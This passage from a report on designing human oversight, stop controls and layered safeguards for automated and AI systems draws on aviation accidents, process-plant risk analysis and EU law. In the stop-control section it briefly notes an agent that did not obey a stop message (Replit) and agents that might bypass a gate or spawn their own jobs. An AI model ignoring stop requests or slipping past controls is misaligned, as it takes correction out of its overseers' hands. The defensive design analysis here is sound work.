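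Each speed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and the pilots could have kept the aircraft stable with suitable pitch and thrust until the correct readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose sharply, and less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the limits of normal flight. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned after about a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

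The pilots detected the problem almost immediately because they heard the autopilot disconnect. The BEA attributes their failure to understand the situation partly to surprise and partly to training, because neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude. The cockpit also contributed, since it displayed no clear message that the measured speeds disagreed. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it.

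The BEA concluded more broadly that aviation safety analyses had assumed pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On this flight, losing control made the fault harder to diagnose, and without a diagnosis the crew found it harder to regain control. The second pilot was not an independent safeguard because both copilots had the same gap in their training.

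### The 737 MAX: pilots as part of the safety calculation

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected its command and the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

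The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond promptly. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had wrongly expected crews to deal with malfunctions within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

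Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail that MCAS controlled. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to interpret several symptoms, most of which suggested other problems, instead of the one clear symptom in the simulator. Boeing's assumptions followed the FAA's guidance at the time, so the NTSB recommended checking other airliners for the same weakness.

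The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes before they lost control. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. They later reported some of the warnings, but not that the control column had shaken or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had described MCAS.

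The FAA (2020) required changes before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down so far that the pilots lose control. Pilots still have procedures to follow and get more training in them, but the FAA also required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, "safe flight is not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew". A designer whose safety case counts on a person to stop a fast AI system should have to meet the same standard.

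### Practice, cockpit design and lost skill

Aviation's main answer to Bainbridge is practice. Pilots can fly by hand on ordinary flights and rehearse emergencies in simulators, much as Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general strategies, such as steadying the aircraft before diagnosing the problem, and pilots need to recognise when to use them. At an industry safety meeting in October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini argued that crews must know when cockpit automation stops helping, as Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026) reports.

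Better displays can shorten the time pilots need to understand a fault. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for tools that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once. Bainbridge also wanted automation to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. This complicates the case for graceful degradation, so a system that drops to a reduced mode should clearly show the operator what it has stopped doing.

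*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the more basic objection that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation, although few of those measures would work without people's ability to adapt. For example, the captain of the Lion Air crew that survived switched the motor off and then back on, confirmed the diagnosis when the problem returned, and switched it off again. Accident reports give a biased picture of this ability because they leave out most of the flights on which a pilot fixed a problem. But adapting requires knowledge and time. Airline pilots train regularly and often have minutes to act, while a clerk who supervises an AI agent may have neither the training nor the time.

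Some evidence suggests that automation erodes skill, but it is not conclusive. The BEA reports that an internal Air France review, carried out after several accidents and incidents, found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. These findings don't establish that automation was the cause. Official inspections were unlikely to resolve the question, because they covered about 80 of the airline's 350,000 flights a year and crews generally knew how to behave when an inspector was on board.

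A 2025 study found that doctors who had got used to AI assistance in colonoscopies detected precancerous growths less often when they worked without it. Critics replied that the study compared periods before and after doctors started using AI and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some or all of the drop. The result is a reason to check whether doctors are losing skill, but not a reliable estimate of how much they lose.

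An organisation can check this itself by having staff regularly handle some cases without AI, which also gives them practice. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct takes about 200 comparable cases in each period, for a four-in-five chance of noticing it. Deliberately making the automation fail is a worse way to keep people alert, because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it. (Planting false invoices among the cases that a reviewer checks is different, since the reviewer's own job is to find errors.)

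### What makes a stop control work

Stopping a system is the simplest way to take over, because the person only has to end the task, not perform it. The 737 MAX had a physical stop control, a pair of switches within the pilots' reach that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. These switches worked regardless of what the software commanded, but they also disconnected the thumb switches that pilots normally use to adjust the stabiliser.

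On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the pilots used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor while the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and then had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. The flight data show electric trim adjustments about half a minute before impact, which required the motor to be connected. The pilots had probably switched it back on to regain their own electric controls. Five seconds after those adjustments, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A stop control should therefore disable the automation but leave people the tools they need to recover.

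A stop button also has to be reachable in the time available. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the company's remote staff connected too late for a stop button to have prevented it, because the car had not waited for them.

A stop control must not depend on the software it is meant to stop. A message telling an agent to stop is only a request, which the model may not follow, as Replit's customer found. A button on a web page has the same weakness if it only sends the model that message. An independent stop cuts power, blocks a network connection or withdraws a permission, so it works even if the model does not follow any message.

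A stop control that sits idle needs regular tests. Each test should cover the whole path, from the person who notices a problem to confirmation that the system has stopped. Testing only the button would miss an expired password or a duty phone that nobody answers.

Finally, someone on duty must have the authority to use it without first proving that something is wrong. Knight Capital had no procedure for this, so its router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. If a needless stop costs S and each minute of a real fault costs D, then stopping immediately is cheaper than waiting m minutes for confirmation when the chance p of a real fault satisfies roughly

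p × D × m > S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 200 payment agents, each sending three payments of $400 a minute. If a fault sends every payment to the wrong account, the company loses $240,000 a minute, or $2.4 million in the ten minutes a manager takes to confirm the fault. If a needless stop costs $20,000, the person on duty should stop the agents without waiting for the manager whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds about one in 120. A company that punishes people for false alarms will in effect set a much higher threshold.

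### Stopping a machine, a fleet or a set of agents

A factory emergency stop usually acts on one machine in one place, and the person who presses it can see the result. Fleets and software agents are harder to stop completely.

| | Factory machine | Robotaxi fleet | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | Anyone beside it | Operations staff, over a network | Staff who control the agents' permissions |
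| What the stop does | Removes power from the moving parts, sometimes after braking them | Refuses new trips and sends each car to a safe place | Blocks further actions and withdraws passwords |
| What may continue | Moving parts that take time to slow down | Cars that are out of contact | Other copies, scheduled jobs and requests already sent to other companies |

Cars running the same software version may all share a newly discovered fault, so one serious failure can justify stopping them all, whereas a worn part in one machine gives little reason to stop others. Operators can avoid some unnecessary disruption by preparing narrower stops in advance, such as for one city, one software version or one type of action. When nobody knows how far a fault extends, the wider stop is usually safer, provided that every car has somewhere suitable to go, because cars that all halt where they are could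 block fire engines.

A stop command may also fail to arrive, especially if the emergency has damaged the network. One solution is a permission that expires unless a central system renews it. If a car's permission to accept passengers lasts ten minutes, the car will stop taking new trips within ten minutes of losing contact. A shorter permission limits the harm more but causes more needless stops when the connection is poor. Renewal must depend on a person or an independent check, since a program that renews every permission automatically would keep a faulty fleet running.

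For software agents, the order of the steps matters.

1. Block new actions at the gate through which all payments, deletions and messages must pass.
2. Withdraw the agents' passwords and access keys, in case one of them has found a way around the gate.
3. Stop the running copies and cancel scheduled jobs, including any that the agents created themselves.
4. Hold whatever is still waiting to go out, and ask banks or other companies to stop requests that have already left.
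5. Keep the logs, so that whoever takes over can see which tasks are unfinished.

The people who repair the damage need separate credentials that stopping the agents does not revoke. If they share the agents' access to the booking system, the stop will lock them out too. They will then have to choose, as the Ethiopian Airlines pilots apparently did, between working without their normal tools and switching the faulty system back on.

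## Adding up the protection layers: a worked design

A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers might add a rule check, a human reviewer and a delay before the money moves. Each sometimes fails, so the designer needs to estimate how many wrong payments will get past all three. Engineers at process plants have made similar estimates for decades. They list what can go wrong, work out which combinations of failures cause harm, and calculate how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

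### Listing the ways to fail

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what could prevent it. Pan and colleagues adapted the method to AI. For an agent that takes unsafe actions, for example, they list causes such as ambiguous instructions and excess permissions, and controls such as confirmation and rollback. Part of an analysis for the payment agent might look like this.

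| Part | How it could fail | How anyone would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Accepts a forged letter with new bank details | The account differs from the one in the contract | Check changes with the supplier |
| Rule check | Compares the payment with a supplier register that already contains the forged details | A monthly comparison of the register with signed contracts | Limit who can change the register |
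| Reviewer | Approves without reading | Planted errors get through | Send fewer requests |
| Recall | Nobody reports the error before the money moves | The real supplier asks where its money is | Notify the supplier when a payment is approved |

To think of possible failures, teams often use prompts such as what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests adding prompts for AI such as "is a lie" and "is biased".

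Going part by part makes it easy to miss combinations of failures. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. Under an AND gate, every event listed must happen for the harm to occur, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. The company loses money if the agent proposes a wrong payment AND the rule check passes it AND the reviewer approves it AND nobody gets it back. The last event has an OR gate beneath it, because a recall fails if nobody reports the error in time or if the bank cannot retrieve the money. If those two events are independent and have probabilities a and b,

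P(recall fails) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With invented values of 40% and one in six, recalls fail half the time.

Drawing the tree also shows shared causes. The event "someone has forged a letter from the supplier" belongs under both the rule check and the reviewer, so multiplying the two branches' probabilities as if they were independent would give the wrong answer.

### What counts as a protection layer

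Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a simpler calculation for one chain of events. AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool*, from the American chemical engineers' institute, explains that analysts apply it to one pair of cause and consequence at a time, after a team has identified the hazard. They multiply the frequency of the first error by the failure probability of each protection layer:

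frequency of harm = frequency of the first error × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Companies developed the method in the 1990s, and analysts have probably used it several million times since, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell, who were among the method's originators, intended it to give only the order of magnitude, so analysts can write each layer's risk reduction as a power of ten and add the exponents. Layers that reduce risk by factors of 10, 10 and 100 together reduce it by a factor of 10,000, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

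A safeguard must meet four conditions to count as a layer.

- It is specific, meaning that it can prevent the particular accident under study. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* points out that the same safeguard may count for one accident and not for another. A $5,000 limit is a layer against a misplaced decimal point that turns $4,000 into $40,000, but not against a forged invoice for $4,000.
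- It is independent of the first error and of the other layers. If an operator's mistake starts the trouble, the same operator's response does not count.
- It is dependable, so that it really achieves the failure probability claimed for it.
- It is auditable, which means that people can test it and keep records of the results.

A layer must also be complete. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and caused a series of explosions. British guidance written afterwards, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires each layer to detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm is only part of a layer, because someone still has to respond and close a valve. A dashboard that highlights suspicious payments is a layer only if somebody watches it and can stop the payments.

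Analysts often overlook small things that a layer depends on. Bridges and colleagues describe studies of pressure relief valves that failed on between 0.1% and 2% of demands. Workers had left a shut-off valve beside the relief valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore credited such a relief valve with only a tenfold reduction in risk until the plant proved or installed something better. Analysts should be equally cautious about crediting a rule check that staff can switch off at a busy month-end.

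### How much credit a person gets

The fuel-storage guidance normally allows a factor of ten at most for an operator's response to an alarm. This factor covers the whole response, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve. To claim more credit, a plant must meet the stricter requirements for safety integrity levels and have a specialist estimate the probability of human error.

Adding people does not necessarily add protection layers. According to Bridges and colleagues, an analyst may count the same work group, such as one shift, only once in a chain of events. They also find that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

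Assuming that a human reviewer cuts the risk from AI errors by a factor of ten would be generous for most reviewers, because they would have to stop 90% of errors. The reviewer in the example below stops 70%, which cuts the risk by a factor of 3.3. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, which cut the risk by a factor of less than 1.2.

### Fifteen losses a year, or thirty-five

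Suppose the agent proposes 200,000 payments a year and 0.5% of them are wrong. (All figures in this design are invented.) The rule check compares each payment with the supplier register and stops 90% of the wrong ones. The reviewer stops 70% of those that remain. The bank then holds each payment for a time, which lets the company recall half of the wrong payments the reviewer missed.

| Stage | Wrong payments left if the layers are independent | Wrong payments left if one forgery fools both checks |
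|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the rule check | 100 | 100 |
| After the reviewer | 30 | 70 |
| After recalls | 15 | 35 |

In the last column, criminals have sent letters that appear to come from real suppliers and give new bank details. Someone has updated the register from those letters, so the rule check passes the payments. The reviewer opens the file, finds the same letter and sees nothing wrong. If two-thirds of the 100 payments that pass the rule check rest on such letters, and the reviewer stops 10% of those and 70% of the others, only 30% are stopped overall. The company loses 35 payments a year instead of 15, even though each safeguard may have performed as claimed when tested separately on ordinary errors.

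The simplest form of LOPA would give the reviewer no credit, since the two checks rely on the same document, which leaves 50 losses. Engineers often face this choice. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers in process plants that can be "almost" independent but share electricity or cooling water. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls full credit too optimistic in such cases and no credit pessimistic. For a new system, it seems sensible to plan for 50 losses until a test that puts the same forgeries through both checks justifies a lower figure. Bridges and colleagues would use a fault tree or an event tree here, because they consider LOPA invalid when layers are not independent.

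The same mistake appears in real analyses. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that operators of British fuel depots had submitted to the safety regulator. Some divided a task into steps and treated errors in those steps as independent without showing that they were, which can make the first error look unrealistically rare. Human factors dominated many of the estimates. Only one of the seven included a test of how much its result would change if an input were wrong.

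### Which improvement buys most

The company can run that test on its own design by changing one figure at a time. The table starts from 35 losses a year.

| Change | Losses a year |
|---|---|
| Add a second reviewer who reads the same documents | 28.5 |
| Halve the agent's errors, to 0.25% | 17.5 |
| Have the rule check stop 95% instead of 90% | 17.5 |
| Recall 75% of the remaining wrong payments instead of 50% | 17.5 |
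| Give the reviewer separate evidence, so that the reviewer stops 70% again | 15 |

Halving the share of errors that any one layer misses halves the losses. Raising the share caught by the rule check from 90% to 95% therefore reduces losses as much as raising the share caught by recalls from 50% to 75%. The second reviewer helps least because both reviewers see a convincing letter, even if their errors are independent for each kind of payment.

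The benefit of a better agent is the least certain. If the agent halves its error rate by avoiding 500 errors that the rule check would have stopped anyway, the forgeries still get through and the company still loses 35 payments.

Costs change the ranking further. Reviewing the 199,100 payments that pass the rule check costs about $800,000 a year at $4 per review. This prevents 15 losses, at a cost of about $53,000 per loss prevented. Suppose the company instead phones the supplier, on a number from an old contract, before it pays into any changed account. If there are 4,000 such payments, each call costs $15, and the calls stop 90% of the forgeries, the company spends $60,000 and loses 20 payments a year, even with no other human review. Here, checking 2% of the payments against a separate source of information is more effective than having a person read the same file for all of them.

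### Do more layers make a system safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning they are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose failures spread too fast to stop. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding parts and interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby, who advocate layered designs, accept that guards bring new hazards. In their example, a driverless car's main software identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

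They propose designing the layers as a whole and giving each a different job. Nuclear plants typically have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it runs, and a shutdown system. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system still helps by reducing the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In the car, a middle layer could have changed lanes early to avoid the unidentified object. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure probabilities of such systems, but a layer can be worth having even if it doesn't lower the calculated probability of failure.

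Perrow's objection carries more weight against complicated layers, such as a second AI model, than against simple ones, such as a payment limit.

Safeguards also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 paper on guards at nuclear sites that redundancy can backfire because each person leaves the work to the others, and because organisations that feel protected take greater risks. The fuel-storage guidance similarly warns that a person who knows someone will check the work may take less care. It advises analysts to claim no reduction in risk from a check if in doubt.

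The payment design shows how much less careful a reviewer would have to become to cancel the benefit of an added layer. Without the settlement delay, and with independent layers, the company would lose 30 payments a year. The delay halves that only if the reviewer still stops 70% of wrong payments. If the reviewer relies on the delay and stops fewer than 40%, the company loses more than it would without the delay. A manager who raises the payment limit because "we can always recall it" could have the same effect. Sagan's argument is a good reason to measure how people behave after a layer is added, for example by planting known errors before and after the change, but it does not establish that extra layers usually fail.

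### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson's more fundamental objection is that these calculations leave out accidents caused by unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. She thinks many accidents happen this way, as when software shut down the Mars lander's engines.

The payment system could fail in this way too. Suppose the rule check holds an invoice until a clerk confirms the order. The agent, whose job is to pay on time, finds the invoice still unpaid on Friday and proposes the payment again under a new reference number. The clerk confirms that the order is real, and the rule check releases both payments. Each part worked as designed, but the company paid twice. A LOPA of the forged-letter scenario would not reveal this failure, however accurate its numbers.

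Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a matter of control.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands and the feedback that pass between them.
3. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it at the wrong moment or in the wrong circumstances, or stops or continues it for too long.
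4. It works out how each unsafe command could arise, even with every part working, and sets a rule to prevent it.

Here the unsafe command is a second "release the payment" for the same invoice. The agent received no feedback that the first payment was on hold. The team could require the payment system to show the agent every hold and to allow only one open payment per invoice.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that other researchers applied STPA to an AI system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. However, STPA does not estimate how often accidents will happen, so the company cannot use it to work out whether to expect 15 losses or 35. Ordinary failures also still matter, because current AI models are unreliable enough to cause many of them.

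LOPA's originators expected analysts to use it on perhaps 1% to 5% of the accident scenarios that a team had already identified, not to find hazards. They complain that companies now spend time on LOPA calculations that they should spend looking for new scenarios. They point out that before Buncefield, most analysts would have predicted a pool of burning petrol rather than a massive explosion, so their calculations would have described the wrong accident. The two approaches therefore work best in sequence, with STPA first to search for ways to cause harm, then LOPA or fault trees to estimate those that people can reasonably quantify.

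### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby say it consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on further claims or directly on evidence. Suppose the company adopts the phone calls and claims that it will lose no more than 20 payments a year.

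| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of proposed payments are wrong | An audit of a random sample | A new type of supplier |
| The rule check stops 90% of them | Past errors run through the code | A corrupted register |
| Phone calls stop 90% of forgeries | Planted forgeries | Staff call the number on the forged letter |
| The company recalls half of the rest | Records of earlier recalls | Errors reported after the money has moved |
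| No important cause of loss is missing | Failure mode analysis and STPA | An interaction that nobody thought of |

The argument also has to justify multiplying the figures, which testing each layer separately cannot do. The last claim is the weakest because it depends on what the team imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to argue against a safety case as well as for it, which seems especially important for that claim. A company whose own staff write the case has an interest in finding it convincing.

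A good case can let engineers infer more from a limited operating record. A year without failure gives only even odds of a second year without failure, but if analysis of the design already justifies 95% confidence that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the same record justifies expecting about ten more. They do not think anyone can reach that confidence about an AI model at present, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough. Engineers might reach it for a short rule check, which is a reason to rest as much of the case as possible on simple parts.

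Operators can also expand a system's use in stages, using the record so far to justify each stage. Koopman objects that early users bear more of the risk if the first stage relies only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree and require the initial analysis to show that the risk is already tolerable when the first users arrive. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend writing the case before the system gets more autonomy. The company must then revise it whenever a new model or tool means the old evidence is no longer valid.

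### What incidents and near misses add

Once the system is in use, incidents show whether the figures in the safety case were right. If the company had adopted the original design, it would have expected 15 losses a year, or about four a quarter. Nine losses in the first quarter would be a strong warning, since there would be only about a 1.5% chance of nine or more if the estimate were right.

Counting near misses can give a clearer answer sooner. About 25 wrong payments should pass the rule check each quarter, and a reviewer who works as claimed should stop 17 or 18 of them. If the reviewer stops only eight and the other 17 are found later, the chance of a reviewer who works as claimed doing that badly is about one in 10,000. The count also points to the reviewer as the weak layer, while losses alone could be due to either a weak reviewer or an error-prone agent.

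Bridges and colleagues count a near miss when an error reaches the last one or two layers, or when someone finds a layer out of order. They believe companies should report 20 to 100 near misses per accident, but put the actual ratio at about two, which they attribute to under-reporting. The ratio also depends on how strong the last layers are. The payment design with 35 losses would produce only 65 near misses, fewer than two per loss, even if staff reported every one.

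Some warning signs come even earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which test the smaller claims in a safety case. If a driverless car should stay a metre away from pedestrians, repeated violations suggest that something is wrong before the car hits anyone. For the payment agent, a useful indicator would be how many bank details staff changed in the register without a phone call.

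The company then has to fix the cause and check that the fix worked. Reliability engineers call this loop a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. It needs a record of exposure, such as the number of payments, and some allowance for incidents that come in clusters. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with the California driverless-car reports. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, another driverless-car company, and both trends remained clear after the researchers allowed for uneven months. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but that could have been chance. Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring in such cases instead of reporting progress.

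## What standards and law require of human oversight and fallback

In the payment example, the company chose its own safeguards and target, but for some AI systems, lawmakers and standards bodies now make part of that choice. Unlike a law, a standard is binding on a company only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The EU has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI, but as of December 2026 the main ones do not apply yet, and they will cover few of the systems described so far.

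### What the EU AI Act will require

Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

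- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is well drafted because it combines a stop control with a fallback path. A drug pump whose button only cut the power would not comply if losing the drug would endanger the patient. The item on automation bias is weaker because a provider could plausibly satisfy it with a warning in the manual, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent the bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Until courts or standards define "effectively", a company whose reviewers miss most errors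 could claim to comply.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because, under THERP's formula for high dependence, a second checker misses about half of the errors the first one missed. Police and border authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

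Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that providers may use redundancy to achieve this, such as backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is optional. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, which suggests mechanisms for safely interrupting a system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. This amounts to a runtime monitor that enforces an operating envelope. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate like aviation's.

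### Later dates and narrow coverage

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system, and many systems fall outside the two articles.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? | From |
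|---|---|---|
| AI that scores loan or job applicants | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety component in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| AI safety component in a factory machine | Indirectly, through new requirements in the machinery rules | August 2, 2028 |
| AI safety component in an aircraft or a driverless car | Indirectly, if rule-makers for those sectors write similar requirements | No fixed date |
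| Agent that pays a company's suppliers | No, because this is not a listed use | – |

The July regulation moved machinery from direct to indirect coverage. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, because the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by the 2028 date.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI model that only saves energy or adds convenience does not perform a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. It still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An energy-saving model in a plant's control system could therefore count or not, depending on whether an independent shutdown system can contain its mistakes.

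Systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason not to change old systems. Suppose a bank starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and later finds a way to make it safer. If the improvement is a significant change, the bank's supplier must meet all the high-risk requirements, which would not apply if the model stayed as it was.

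Companies that provide or use AI must already support their staff's understanding of it, but since July they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is not affected by the AI Act's delay. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

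At this kind of human checkpoint, a person reviews the case after the system has decided, and only if someone asks, instead of approving the action beforehand.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends, or by having one firm produce the score and another formally make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

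The Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

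The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant would therefore not get the explanation they were entitled to.

The judgment describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains, but it does not ban credit scores. The court explained in a press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

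For designers, a person's influence on the result matters more than their place in the process. The court did not say how much influence is enough. A bank could plant wrong scores to test whether its clerks read the files, but even if the clerks caught them, that might not settle the legal question, because the court's test concerned how strongly the bank relies on the score, not whether it has good reasons to. It is also less clear how the judgment applies when one company's model recommends and its own clerk decides. European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

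Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would turn its prohibition into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi opposes this and fears that human intervention would become a formality. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package on October 21. The European Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing Article 22 stands until both institutions agree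 on a text.

### Aviation: proposals and a roadmap

The AI Act applies to aircraft only through aviation rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps to write. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers AI assurance (the evidence that a model works as intended), human factors and ethics.

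EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 is assistance, where the AI supplies information or advice and a person decides. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which takes two forms. In cooperation, the simpler form, the AI carries out tasks towards a goal the person has set. In collaboration, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal and can adjust the division of work as they go. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent.

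The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. A cockpit tool that compares diversion airports for the crew belongs at Level 1. An AI that lands an airliner because the pilot is incapacitated, like the virtual co-pilot Traverse sketches, would presumably belong at Level 3. EASA has so far published only exploratory guidance for that level, so it has started with cases where a pilot can still intervene. That is cautious, but Level 2 still raises the problem Bainbridge described, because a pilot who shares work with a capable AI gets less practice at doing all of it.

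None of this binds airlines or manufacturers yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's Level 3 guidance, released in June, also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

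The FAA has published a plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), but no proposed rules. The roadmap distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing. Evidence about learned AI remains valid until someone updates the system, whereas evidence about learning AI can become out of date during a flight. The FAA intends to work within existing safety requirements, starting with lower-risk uses and expanding to others as experience accumulates. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people and companies that build and use it.

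### Functional safety standards for factories and cars

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, barely covers AI. Its tables of software techniques list the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Developers may still use the technique if they justify doing so, but the standard gives no guidance on how to justify it. The standard's usual methods depend on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, and a trained model has no such part.

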